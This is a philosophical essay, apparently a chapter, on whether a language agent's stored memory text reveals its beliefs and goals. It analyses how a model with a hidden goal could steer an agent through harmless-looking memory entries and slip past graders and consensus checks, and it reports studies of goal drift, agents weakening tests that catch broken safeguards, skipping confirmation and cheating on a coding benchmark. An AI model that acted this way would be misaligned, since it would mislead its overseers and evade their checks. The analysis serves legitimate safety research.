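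Another way is to point to where the behaviour came from, for example by explaining it as a product of training on human text. Butlin's requirement that desires have the right kind of history is somewhat similar. Grzankowski and colleagues find that neither approach is decisive and that both tend to presuppose their conclusions. They conclude that ordinary practice gives people a reason, though not a conclusive one, to attribute knowledge, beliefs and desires to language models. They are much more cautious about consciousness, because it requires more of a system.

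This is a good answer to Perrier and Bennett's broadest claim. John's inconsistent advice about aspirin doesn't show that he has no beliefs, just as a tired pharmacist's inconsistent advice wouldn't. The answer is less help to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, who need the agent to act on the particular beliefs and desires written in its files. People don't ordinarily treat a written record as decisive about what someone believes or wants. If a man writes in his diary that he has forgiven his brother but crosses the street whenever he sees him, his friends will judge by his behavior. They will still learn something from the diary, perhaps that he would like to have forgiven his brother, but only because they can compare it with how he behaves.

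## The objection that the underlying model stays opaque

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that the network writing a language agent's plans is mostly unreadable, but argue that people can predict the agent anyway. They think people can check an agent's text memory against its behaviour, just as a man's friends can check his diary against what he does without knowing anything about his neurons.

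### Plans and the network behind them

The argument uses a distinction between personal and subpersonal processes. Maya goes to the shop because she wants milk and believes the shop is open. This is a fact about her as a person, and she can tell her flatmate about it. She can't say how her brain moves her legs or recognises the shop door, and those processes are subpersonal. In a language agent, the beliefs, desires and plans in the stored text are at the personal level, and the workings of the underlying model are subpersonal.

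An opaque mechanism can still produce predictable behaviour, just as Maya's flatmate can say when she will go out without ever having seen her brain.

Experience with people's words gives us less reason to trust what a model writes than what a person writes. People learn over a lifetime how others' words relate to their actions. Someone whose colleague promises a report by Friday knows roughly how often such promises are kept and what pressures lead people to promise too much. They can also ask what they would have meant by the same words, because they and the colleague are both human. A language model probably uses most words as people do, but nobody has lifelong experience of how a model's stated aims relate to its actions, and what people learn about one model may not apply to its successor.

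Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also mention whole brain emulation, which would copy a human brain neuron by neuron. People could explain the copy's behavior by its reasons, as they do with humans, but making one is very difficult. A language agent copies folk psychology instead of the brain. But a brain copy would include whatever connects a person's words to their actions, whereas a different mechanism connects a language agent's sentences about beliefs and goals to what it does.

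The comparison with neurons also assumes that the model is only a part of the agent. We don't expect Maya's visual cortex to have goals that differ from hers. An advanced language model might have goals of its own, and then it would be more like a second agent inside the first than a part of its brain.

### The agent, the model and the character

Suppose a museum uses a language agent as a guide to a reconstructed medieval village. The agent's memory file contains the sentences "You are Wat, a miller in 1350" and "The sun goes round the Earth". Three things in this system might have beliefs.

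- The agent is the whole system of scaffold, model and file. It tells visitors that the sun goes round the Earth, and by the stored-sentence rule it believes this.
- The underlying model, if someone asks it the same question without the file, answers that the Earth goes round the sun.
- The character is Wat, the miller whose lines the model is writing. He may think the plague is a punishment from God, even though the file doesn't mention the plague, because the model fills in what a miller of that time would probably have believed.

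*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) explains why models fill in characters like this. A language model learns from documents by many people, each with their own beliefs and goals. If a document begins with the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient, a model must guess what else such an author believes to predict the rest. Andreas argues that models therefore sometimes form a partial representation of the author's beliefs, desires and intentions, which influences the text they produce.

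Andreas illustrates this with a small experiment. He generated 10,000 short documents for an imaginary encyclopedia. About a third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another, and the rest believed everything in both sets, including the contradictions. He trained a small network to predict the text without telling it who wrote what. A simple classifier given only the network's internal state partway through a document identified the type of author 98% of the time. When he set that state to its average for the first type of author, the network produced that type's statements 89% of the time.

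The network as a whole had no consistent view, since one document could contradict the next. Andreas concludes that we should not expect a model trained on authors who disagree to have its own beliefs about the points they dispute. In such a model, beliefs belong only to the people it represents while processing a particular text.

Larger models behave in a similar way, though less neatly. Andreas describes a test by Lin and colleagues with questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, a model answered truthfully about 38% of the time. This rose to 58% when the prompt described a Professor Smith who answered carefully, and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. Neither prompt included any information about the questions. So a sentence in an agent's file may affect what the agent says about subjects that the sentence doesn't mention.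 For example, a backstory that describes an agent as a ruthless negotiator might also make it willing to bluff, even if the backstory doesn't mention bluffing.

A commenter on the online version of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's paper raised a related worry. The commenter argued that language models do something like simulating people, and that simulated people, like real ones, probably have unstated goals. The model may also have tendencies that influence which kind of person it simulates. Developers know roughly what those tendencies are because they know what produced them, but the commenter asked how anyone could tell whether this rough knowledge was good enough.

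Andreas's conclusion may not remove the worry about what the model itself believes, because Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, find strong evidence that models do represent the world. One of their main examples is a model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Probes could tell from the model's internal activity alone whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. The model also played equally well in games that began with an opening move left out of its training.

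The two findings are compatible because every list of moves described the same kind of board, whereas the encyclopedia's authors contradicted one another. A model can represent facts that are consistent across its training text, such as how Othello works, without having its own opinion on matters where people differ. Developers also train modern chatbots further, with rewards for helpful answers, but Andreas's toy network had no such training.

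Goldstein and Levinstein are much less sure that these systems have stable tendencies to act. They say that questions about representation mainly concern the model, while questions about action mainly concern the chatbot that developers build from it. Their most striking evidence for such tendencies comes from coding agents, which break a goal into parts, write and test code, and try something else when a plan fails. But users set the goals, each session starts without memories, and training seems to produce a patchwork of habits rather than a clear order of priorities. The lack of memories is less of a problem for agents that save notes between sessions. And people often pursue goals that others have given them, so the fact that a user set a goal isn't a reason to think the agent lacks it.

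They are most concerned about the sensitivity to wording that Perrier and Bennett also criticise, and they suggest two possible explanations. Each session might produce a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, so that an agent playing chess has no interest in writing poetry. Or a single goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain all the different behaviour, in which case what the model says may differ from what it believes. The second explanation is a mild version of the worry that a model has hidden goals.

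| Candidate | Where its beliefs and goals would be | How long they would last | What the file reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | In the stored text, as the scaffold and model use it | Until the text changes | Most of them, if the model acts on the text |
| The underlying model | In the weights | Until developers change or replace the model | Nothing directly |
| The character | In the model's activity during a call | One call, though a similar prompt would produce a similar character | The description the model started from, but not what it added |

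If the model or the character has its own goals that influence the plans, the file is an incomplete record of what the system is pursuing.

### Could a model hide its own goal?

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine a future model called GPT-10 that has unexpectedly developed its own goals. When a scaffold asks GPT-10 to plan a Valentine's Day party, the model might write a plan that secretly serves those goals instead.

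Proponents of reading an agent's beliefs and goals from its text memory think it would be very difficult for the opaque underlying model to secretly steer the agent. Nobody tells the model that its replies control an agent, or how the scaffold works, so it has no reason to mislead anyone and doesn't know what effects its replies would have. Its weights also stay fixed while the agent runs, so to follow a long-term plan, it would have to write something into the agent's memory, where people could read it.

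One reader of the online version was not convinced, and expected that powerful language agents would need either reinforcement learning or a much more capable underlying model. Reinforcement learning would make the model better at its tasks, but also more like AlphaGo and more likely to come up with dangerous strategies that nobody expected. It might also push the model's text away from ordinary English, towards something more efficient or towards hidden codes. A much more capable model might do most of the dangerous planning internally, and could work out from its prompts and memories what kind of program was calling it.

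In reply, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini asked the reader to imagine being GPT-4. Hundreds of thousands of people send it prompts every day, and it forgets each one after answering. Occasionally a prompt asks how someone with certain beliefs and desires would act, or how important a sentence is. To misuse the agent behind these prompts, the model would have to do three things:

1. Work out that the prompts come from an agent that can act in the world.
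2. Form a plan for steering the agent towards its own goals.
3. Store the plan where later calls will find it but observers won't notice it.

The reader answered that other users' prompts are irrelevant, since each call deals with only one prompt. An agent's prompt may be long and full of text in the model's own style. It may list several failed attempts at a problem and explain why each failed, and these may be exactly the ideas the model would have tried first. A capable model could guess that the same model wrote this text in earlier calls. The reader added that a highly intelligent agent must learn from its own attempts, so information about how the agent works has to be in either the weights or the prompts.

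The reader is more convincing on this point. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini need a model that is intelligent enough to do the planning for an AGI but does not notice that it is doing so, and they give no evidence that such a model is possible. Their imagined prompts are also unusually uninformative. When programmers tell a coding agent to run the tests before committing code, the instruction makes it fairly plain to the model that its replies will have effects.

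The reader granted part of their argument about storage. A model that was not trained to be an agent, and whose weights didn't change, could probably store information only where people could see it. But the model might not need to store its plan. If a certain prompt leads it to a plan, it only has to leave the agent's memory in a state that will lead the next call to the same plan. The reader also thought a model might have learned from human feedback which plans not to write down.

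Fixed weights make unrecorded goals easier to detect in one respect, because any goal that training put in the weights is present in every call. Suppose a city council uses a language agent to choose its software, and training has given the underlying model a slight preference for products that run on the same model. Each month the agent compares the bids and records a sensible reason for its choice, such as faster customer support. After three years, most of the council's software runs on that model. The preference doesn't appear in the agent's memory file, so an inspector could discover it only by comparing the winning bids with the rejected ones.

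The model in this agent does not know that it is part of an agent, and it has neither formed nor stored a plan, so it meets none of the three conditions on the list. A model needs all three for a deliberate plot, but a consistent bias can steer an agent towards something nobody intended without any plot.

Suppose the model has a goal in its weights and a plan with several stages, in which it must first get the agent's spending limit raised and then use the higher limit. The file may record that the limit is now £50,000, which is true and looks harmless. On the next call, the model can combine that fact with its goal and continue the plan. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are right that the stored information would not be secret, but its purpose could still be hidden.

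The reader did not show that each call would arrive at the same plan. If a plot needs 20 consecutive calls to continue it, and each has a 90% chance of doing so, the plot has about a 12% chance of succeeding. At 99% per call, the chance is about 82%. A call that fails to continue the plot might also expose it, for example by noting in the file that nobody had approved the higher limit. The biased software buyer doesn't need this consistency, because it can choose fairly one month in ten and still get most of what its bias favours.

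The reader also assumed that the model had a harmful goal. Recognising that it is part of an agent would give a model an opportunity to pursue such a goal, but would not give it the goal. The plot also needs stable tendencies to act, and Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether models have them. A model whose behaviour changes with every rewording of its prompt will be bad at sticking to a secret plan. It will also be bad at following the goal in its file, so customers will want developers to make it more reliable. As developers succeed, instability will offer less protection against secret plans.

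Another commenter argued that developers would train special versions of language models to act as agents. Kirk-Giannini replied that such a model, left to operate in the world, is quite different from a language agent like those in Smallville. He said that he and Goldstein were claiming only that some ways of building a language agent are safer, so pointing to other ways that are not safer is no objection. The commenter pointed out that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also wrote in their paper that people will likely adopt language agents.

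This criticism is fair because the estimated reduction in risk depends on whether developers choose a safe design. If training models with rewards to act as agents gives better results, developers may do so and keep the readable files, but the model would then have the experience that the safety argument assumes it lacks.

### What the safeguards would cost

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest several ways to protect against an underlying model with its own goals. The simplest is to avoid very advanced models. They considered GPT-4 already excellent at practical reasoning, so developers could improve agents by giving them longer memories, faster reasoning and better ways to act on the world. The agent would become more capable while its opaque underlying model stayed about as capable as one people already know.

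Keeping an older model means giving up performance. A developer who does this has to compete with others who don't, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini do not explain why the others would avoid newer models. The agent may also become harder to understand in a different way. In the online discussion, one participant hoped to get complex behaviour by combining many models that each do a simple task, such as finding flaws in a plan and then fixing them. The reader who had raised the hidden-goal objection replied that such a system might call its models a million times before giving an answer. People might understand each call without understanding what the whole system was doing. Faster reasoning would make this worse, because people would have less time to read each plan.

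Developers who use an advanced model could have GPT-4 grade its plans, and investigate the model whenever a plan fails. This could catch an openly harmful plan with little effort. But dangerous plans are probably rare, so false alarms would be a problem. Suppose one plan in 10,000 is dangerous, and the grader catches 95% of dangerous plans and wrongly fails 1% of harmless ones. Out of 10,000 plans, it will fail about 100 harmless ones and usually the dangerous one. Developers would have to stop the agent and investigate about 100 times to find one real problem, and they would be tempted to make the grader more lenient.

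The grader also has to understand plans from a more capable model. A weaker model might reject an excellent plan because it looked ineffective, just as commentators misjudged AlphaGo's move 37, or approve a dangerous one because it couldn't foresee the consequences. It would probably approve each of the software buyer's monthly choices, since each is reasonable by itself. To notice the bias, it would need to compare years of decisions, and it might share the bias if its training was similar.

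The suggestion to act only when ten copies of the model recommend the same plan works well against random mistakes. If each copy has a 20% chance of recommending the same bad plan, and the copies err independently, all ten will do so about once in ten million times. The check works less well against a goal in the weights, because all ten copies have it. It would also make an agent hesitate over good plans. If each copy independently recommends the best plan 90% of the time, all ten will agree on it only 35% of the time. The scaffold could accept a majority instead, but that would let through more mistakes.

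Finally, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini hope that probing a model's inner beliefs will make deception harder. They cite work by Burns and colleagues, who looked for an internal distinction between true and false statements. Goldstein and Levinstein note that others think such studies are flawed, and Levinstein is one of the critics. Better probes could reveal the software buyer's bias even though it appears nowhere in the text. But to build them, researchers would need to understand the network itself better, which readable plans were supposed to make unnecessary.

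## Whether the stored text drives what the agent does

To find out whether a stored sentence affects an agent, an experimenter can change the sentence, keep everything else the same, and count how often the agent then takes a particular action. She doesn't need to understand the underlying model to do this.

### Editing one sentence

This edit test compares two probabilities:

$$\Delta = P(\text{action} \mid \text{sentence}) - P(\text{action} \mid \text{its negation})$$

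If $\Delta$ is close to 1, the sentence decides what the agent does. If it is close to 0, the agent behaves much the same with either version. A negative value means the agent does the opposite of what a reader would expect. This would happen with BabyAGI if someone edited its file and the wrapper then reversed each task.

Suppose a hotel uses a language agent to answer booking requests. The agent's memory file contains the sentences "Guests may bring dogs" and "Greet guests politely". For each sentence, an experimenter sends the agent a request from a guest with a dog 100 times with the sentence as written and 100 times with it negated. The counts below are invented.

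| Stored sentence | Action | Runs with the sentence | Runs with its negation | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guests may bring dogs | Accepts the booking | 94 of 100 | 6 of 100 | 0.88 |
| Greet guests politely | Opens with a polite greeting | 99 of 100 | 91 of 100 | 0.08 |

The first sentence controls what the agent does about dogs, but the second hardly matters because the underlying model is polite to nearly everyone anyway. Someone who only compared the unedited file with the agent's behaviour would see a close match for both sentences. The difference of 0.08 is also uncertain, since with 100 runs on each side the true value could be anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.14.

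Deleting a sentence is a different test from negating it. If the agent accepts the dog in 70 of 100 runs when its file doesn't mention dogs, the permission raises the acceptance rate by only 24 percentage points, and the ban lowers it by 64.

The measured effect also depends on whether the experimenter changes the sentence in the memory file or in the prompt. The counts in the table assume that the sentence always reaches the prompt. If the scaffold retrieves it for only half of the requests about dogs, the agent accepts 70% of the rest, as it does by habit. Editing the file then changes the acceptance rate from 82% to 38%, and $\Delta$ halves from 0.88 to 0.44. Comparing the two values of $\Delta$ shows how much of the sentence's influence is lost in the scaffold and how much in the model.

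Even a value of 1 would not rule out a hidden goal. The city council's software buyer could respond to every written criterion and still favour products that run on its own model whenever two bids tie on those criteria.

### What happened in Smallville

Park and colleagues came close to an edit test, but they removed whole kinds of memory instead of changing single sentences. After two simulated days, they interviewed the agents with questions such as "What will you be doing at 10 am tomorrow?" They collected answers from the full agent, three versions with less access to the memory stream, and crowdworkers who had watched the agent's life and answered in character. Then 100 evaluators ranked the answers by believability, and Park and colleagues turned the rankings into scores with TrueSkill, a system for rating video-game players.

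| Who answered | Rating |
|---|---|
| Full agent | 29.89 |
| Agent without reflections | 26.88 |
| Agent without reflections or plans | 25.64 |
| Crowdworker | 22.95 |
| Agent without any stored memories | 21.21 |

Every difference was statistically significant except the one between the crowdworkers and the agents without memories. Park and colleagues put the gap between the full agent and the one without memories at eight standard deviations. The standard deviation here measures uncertainty about a rating, which shrinks as more people vote, so the figure doesn't show how different the answers were.

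Individual answers are easier to interpret, and they clearly show that the stored text affected what the agents said. An agent called Abigail denied knowing her acquaintance Rajiv when she had no access to her memories, but described his enthusiasm for poetry and art when she did. Another agent, Maria, could not say what to give Wolfgang for his birthday until she had access to her reflections, and then she suggested books about mathematical music composition.

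But the evaluators judged only what the agents said, and an agent can give a believable answer about what it will do at ten o'clock tomorrow and then do something else. The versions without memories were also never run in Smallville. They answered questions about the full agent's life there, because separate simulations would have diverged and been hard to compare. Park and colleagues think, plausibly, that this understates the differences, but it doesn't show what the agents would have done over two days without their files.

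The best evidence about actions is how news spread among the agents. At the start, only Sam knew that he was running for mayor, and only Isabella knew about her party. At the end, Park and colleagues interviewed all 25 agents and searched their memory streams for the conversations in which they had heard the news.

| News | What Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini wrote | What Park and colleagues counted |
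|---|---|---|
| Sam's candidacy | By the end of the day, "everyone in Smallville is talking about his electoral chances" | After two days, 8 of 25 agents knew, including Sam |
| Isabella's party | She met every resident and invited them | 12 of the other 24 agents had heard about it, and 5 of them came |

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini thus describe written goals as having much more reach in the town than they did. Park and colleagues may have encouraged this, since they also write that Sam's candidacy gradually became the talk of the town. Isabella did act on her goal, since her file contained an intention to hold a party and she held one. But the lower counts show that a reader of her file could not have predicted who would hear about it.

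The seven invited agents who stayed away matter more for the dispute. Three cited a conflicting commitment, such as Rajiv's upcoming show, and the other four said they were interested but had not planned to come. Predicting attendance from what the invited agents said they wanted would therefore have been right for at most eight of the twelve, compared with about six for a coin toss.

Park and colleagues do not explain the four absences. The scaffold may not have retrieved the invitation when it prompted the model to plan the day. Something similar happened in Tom's interview. He said he meant to discuss the election with Isabella at the party, if there was one, because he had retrieved a memory of that plan but not of the invitation.

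### When the model expects something else

Some of the errors in Smallville came from what the underlying model had learned in training. Yuriko said her neighbour Adam Smith had written *Wealth of Nations*. Several agents walked into an occupied one-person dormitory bathroom, because dormitory bathrooms usually have room for several people. Park and colleagues suggest calling it a "one-person bathroom" in the text that agents receive. That would be a simple edit test, but they do not report trying it.

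Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, tested whether a model's stated beliefs predict its actions. They used the Trust Game, in which a player receives $10 and decides how much to send to a second player. The amount sent triples, and the second player chooses how much to return. Three open models from 2024 played the first player as 50 invented people who differed in age, political views, personality and other traits.

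Beforehand, Mannekote and colleagues asked each model how such traits would affect the amount sent. They used a rank correlation to compare the predicted order with the order in the simulated games. It is 1 when the orders match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. When the models predicted dollar amounts, the median correlation over nine traits was 0.83 for Gemma 2 27B, 0.50 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0 for Llama 3.1 8B. But Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.80 when the question was about trust in general, without mentioning the game. These medians are rough, since a trait with only two values can score only 1 or −1.

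In a further experiment, the prompt included beliefs that were either the model's own predictions or altered versions of them. The table shows how well the simulated behaviour matched these beliefs.

| Beliefs in the prompt | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (compared with the model's own predictions) | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| The model's own predictions | About 0 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
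| Slightly altered predictions | 0.08 | 0.30 | −0.14 |
| Heavily altered predictions | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The Llama models acted on written beliefs that agreed with what they already expected, and mostly ignored those that didn't. This could easily mislead an inspector, because a stored sentence would seem to drive the agent's behaviour whenever training had already produced the same behaviour. John Lin's false sentence about aspirin contradicts what the model learned in training, so on these results the model would often act on its training instead.

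I would not generalise far from three small models and one game, and Mannekote and colleagues expect that models which reason at length before answering may do better. They also had the models forecast their own moves against an opponent with a fixed strategy. For most combinations of model and opponent, the models' errors grew as they forecast further ahead, from one round to six.

### Records and lessons

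*Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiments closest to an edit test on an agent's memory. The experiments cover four designs for agents that store experience from earlier tasks and use it in later ones, with 13 underlying models and 9 sets of tasks. The agents store two kinds of text. Raw experience is a step-by-step record of a past attempt, such as opening a shop's order page, sorting it by date and reading off the newest total. Condensed experience is a general lesson, such as "Check the order page before answering questions about spending".

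Zhao and colleagues altered one kind of stored text at a time, either the records or the lessons, and measured how often the agents succeeded. They emptied the records, shuffled their steps, or swapped them for records of unrelated tasks. They emptied the lessons, garbled them, replaced them with irrelevant ones, or filled the space with symbols such as "%$#&".

Emptying the records or swapping in unrelated ones made the agents much less successful on most tasks. Tampering with the lessons usually made little difference, for larger models as well as smaller ones. One design stores only lessons, so its agents could not have been ignoring them in favor of records. Deleting the lessons made those agents less successful at using websites, but replacing them with meaningless symbols hardly did. Having a block of text in that place seems to have helped, whatever it contained. Experiments that compare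 an agent with its memory to one without it, including the interviews in Smallville, may therefore mistakenly credit a sentence's meaning with an effect that comes from something else.

Zhao and colleagues offer three explanations:

1. Many lessons are vague or do not fit the task at hand. Among website tasks that agents completed without lessons but failed with them, the most common problem was usually that the lesson distracted the agent from what the user wanted. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on shopping tasks, this accounted for 45% of such failures.
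2. The models give more weight to nearby text. The researchers estimated how much each part of the prompt contributed to the output of an open model, Qwen3-32B. The lessons contributed little, and the record of the current task dominated the later stages of the network's processing.
3. Some tasks need no stored experience because the model already knows enough. On 100 questions from a test that requires combining several facts, an agent answered 62 correctly with its memory intact and between 63 and 65 with the memory damaged in any of seven ways. On a harder test it went from 48 to between 43 and 47. Differences this small could easily be chance.

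If the first explanation is right, agents are not simply ignoring their lessons, because a lesson that distracts an agent still influences it. Success rates can hide this influence, since an agent that takes a different route to the right page still succeeds. An edit test that counted actions instead of successes might show more influence than Zhao and colleagues found.

This result makes it harder to infer an agent's beliefs from its files. General statements are the easiest to read and look most like beliefs, but long records of clicks and page contents, which are hard to interpret at a glance, had more influence on what the agent did. Smallville's reflections are also general statements, and they did change what Maria said about the birthday present. But she was answering an interview question, and the reflection contained the fact she needed to answer it.

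Zhao and colleagues tested stored lessons but did not test stored goals. An agent might ignore advice on how to search a shop but still follow an instruction to buy shoes.

### Keeping to a written goal

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models manage a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, a block of instructions that stays at the start of the model's context, contained a goal such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. The agents then received emails and news articles that pushed them towards the opposite goal, such as higher profits, without instructing them to change. Goal drift is how much the share of the budget invested in stocks that serve the written goal falls, compared with a run without this pressure. An agent that invests 80% of its budget in those stocks without pressure and 60% with it has a drift of 0.2.

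When the goal was stated plainly, drift ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimise emissions, and from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profits. Drift fell significantly for every model and both goals when added sentences told the agent that this was its "one and only goal" and that it should ignore the other. The wording of the goal therefore affected drift considerably, which is evidence that the text influenced what the agents did.

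Some of the high scores under the plain wording may not be failures. A human fund manager whose investors kept writing to object to emissions might reasonably take emissions into account unless told not to. The messages worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, qualities that developers train into models, so the agents may have been interpreting a short goal in light of that training.

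In a harder version, the agents had to pursue profit for a while as a means to the written goal, then switch back to that goal by themselves. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch in 240 runs, some with more than 90,000 tokens (the chunks of text that models process) of earlier activity. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. The agents were generally worse at selling the stocks they no longer needed than at buying the right ones.

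Arike and colleagues tested possible causes of this drift. When they replaced the first phase with an equally long stretch of one repeated token, drift was low, so distance from the goal in the text probably wasn't the cause. When they replaced the agent's past replies with random strings, drift rose with the number of replies, which suggests that the agents were copying patterns in their own earlier behaviour. Most of the correlations behind this finding were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive.

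If they are right, the agents were still acting on text, but the most influential text was the record of what the agent had been doing, not the sentence that stated its goal. This fits what Zhao and colleagues found about records and lessons in a quite different setting.

Isabella's drift was milder. Other agents kept suggesting ideas for her party, such as a Shakespeare reading, and she rarely refused. Eventually she told an interviewer that she was very interested in literature. Park and colleagues attribute this to training that made the underlying model too cooperative.

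### Newer models and inherited records

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the investment simulation with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Apart from minor fluctuations, none drifted over 30 steps of pressure, though all were given the more explicit wording of the goal. The older GPT-4o mini still drifted.

The newer models were then given a record of 30 steps in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and had to carry on from there. Qwen3 and the standard Gemini continued the drift and made it worse. Versions that reason before they answer resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the written goal. An agent could easily inherit another model's drift in practice, for instance if a company upgrades the agent's model and keeps its files.

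Another of their experiments is almost exactly an edit test. After an agent had spent 15 steps maximising profit, the researchers changed the goal in its system prompt to minimising emissions, left the rest of the context alone, and watched the next 10 steps. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, so their $\Delta$ is close to 1. Qwen3 and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximising profit, so their $\Delta$ is close to 0, while the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched. Menon and colleagues could not tell whether the models that kept the old goal had missed the change or had chosen to follow the earlier record.

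The same sentence, in the same place in an identical scaffold, therefore controlled what one model did and had almost no effect on another.

The researchers also tested what happens when two written goals conflict. The system prompt told the agent to pursue profit, and a user message told it to cut emissions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in all ten runs, while the Gemini models and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly followed the user. The text governed every model's behaviour in this test, but someone who had read only the system prompt would have predicted the wrong behaviour for some of them. A model's choice in this test also did not reliably predict whether it would drift in the other tests. Qwen3, for example, did well in this one but badly in the others.

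Results were better in a second simulation, in which agents sorted an emergency-room queue by a rule that put insured patients first. Most models went back to the rule even after reading a record of another model breaking it. The task was simpler, and the researchers ran each experiment only five times.

### Stating the goal and doing something else

Arike and colleagues asked their agents at the end of each run what goal they were pursuing. The answers matched the behaviour fairly well, so an inspector could have detected goal drift by asking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which hardly drifted, never stated the wrong goal, while GPT-4o mini did so in most runs.

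This may be harder with newer models. In one experiment by Menon and colleagues, the written instructions were to cut emissions first and switch to profit once the fund passed a threshold. GPT-4o mini ran the fund through the first phase and ten steps beyond it before a newer model took over. Most of the newer models correctly identified profit as the current goal and put all new money into profitable stocks. But they kept the low-emission stocks the fund already held, although the instructions required them to use the whole budget.

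Menon and colleagues count this as goal drift, and it scores high on their measure. Suppose the fund had put equal sums into low-emission stocks for 26 quarters, and the new model then put the same sum each quarter into profitable stocks for ten quarters and sold nothing. At steady prices, 72% of the money would still be in low-emission stocks. If the earlier period lasted 42 quarters, the figure would be 81%. This arithmetic may partly explain why they found more drift after longer first phases.

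It is debatable whether the agents abandoned their goal, since every purchase served it, but most of the fund would be invested against it. An inspector who checked only an agent's stated goal and latest trades would find nothing wrong, so she would have to look at the whole portfolio. The four absent party guests are a simpler case of the same gap between stated goals and actions, since they said they wanted to go but did not include the party in their plans for the day.

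### Notes that influence too much

In all of these failures, the text has too little influence. *The Memory Trap* (Liang and Fernández Fisac, 2026) found text with too much influence in six recent models, including GPT-5.6 and models from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, Opus and Fable families. The paper compared agent sessions with and without memory notes from earlier work.

In some of the earlier sessions, a user had asked the agent to skip confirmation during minor coding chores. Agents with notes from these sessions skipped confirmation and checking in simulated high-stakes tasks, some unrelated to coding. In other sessions, the agent had properly repaired outdated software tests. Agents with notes about that work weakened correct tests that were catching broken safeguards. The notes also made agents cheat more on ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks designed to reveal cheating, and the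 increase was larger for the stronger Sonnet and Opus models.

Such a note has a strong effect in the edit test, yet a reader of the file would still be misled about what the agent will do. Someone who reads "The user does not want to be asked for confirmation" and knows that it came from renaming files would not expect the agent to move money without asking. To catch this, an experimenter has to test situations where the sentence should make no difference as well as those where it should.

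Liang and Fernández Fisac trace the problem to two stages. Sometimes the agent writes a note that is broader than the user's request, which an inspector could spot by comparing the note with the conversation. At other times the problem arises when the agent acts on its memory, and reading the notes wouldn't reveal it.

### Where the text governs

The evidence supports different answers for different kinds of stored text.

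| Stored text and conditions | Does it govern the agent? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit goal in every prompt, with no record of contrary behaviour | Yes, in recent models | Arike and colleagues, Menon and colleagues |
| The same goal after a long record of contrary behaviour | Partly, and it depends on the model | Menon and colleagues |
| A step-by-step record of a similar task | Yes, on most tasks | Zhao and colleagues |
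| A general lesson from earlier tasks | Hardly | Zhao and colleagues |
| Information about something the model already knows | Hardly | Zhao and colleagues |
| A belief that contradicts the model's expectations | Hardly, in three models from 2024 | Mannekote and colleagues |
| A preference noted during a minor task | Yes, including where it should not | Liang and Fernández Fisac |

The evidence best supports Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini on the stored sentences they care about most, the goals that a person writes and the scaffold puts in every prompt. Even for these goals, their claim that the functional roles of stored sentences are "enforced by the architecture" is too strong, because editing a goal redirected some models but not others under the same scaffold. Anthropic more accurately describes its instruction files as context that the model may not follow.

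A scaffold could make the stored text more likely to drive what the agent does. It could restate the goal at intervals, or remove records of contrary behaviour when the goal changes, though this would also remove the text the agent uses best. It could also choose memories with the method described in *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which ranks stored memories by their estimated causal effect on the current answer. In effect, the scaffold would run a small edit test before each answer, and an inspector could read the results to see which sentences affected it. The method would not make the memories more accurate, because a false sentence can also have a large effect.

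The edit test is least practical for the sentences that matter most for safety, such as "Do not harm humans". Experimenters can't run an agent hundreds of times in real emergencies with the sentence negated, so they have to use simulations. Rare failures are also hard to measure. If an agent breaks such a rule once in 10,000 runs, an experimenter who tries 100 runs has a 99% chance of seeing no violation.

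## Whether written reasoning reports the real reasons

The underlying model writes the plans in a language agent's memory. In Smallville, it wrote Eddy's schedule for the day and the insight that Klaus was dedicated to his research. These files contain the model's account of why an agent acts, and that account can be wrong, just as a man who snaps at a colleague may sincerely blame the colleague's report when the real cause was a bad night's sleep.

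### Faithfulness and monitorability

Most recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A chain of thought is faithful to the degree that it reports what produced the answer. Researchers cannot read the real causes directly from the network, so they often test faithfulness by prediction. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, call an explanation faithful if people who read it can correctly predict what the model will do with a range of other inputs.

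Suppose a travel agent program books the Grand Hotel and writes that it chose the Grand for the short walk to the station. If that is the real reason, the program should pick another hotel when the listing puts the Grand far from the station. When the walk is short, it should pick the Grand wherever the hotel appears in the search results. If the order of the results decides the choice, the stated reason is not the real one, even if the hotel is close to the station. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose comparing GPT-4's list of pros and cons with the way its plans change, which tests faithfulness in this sense.

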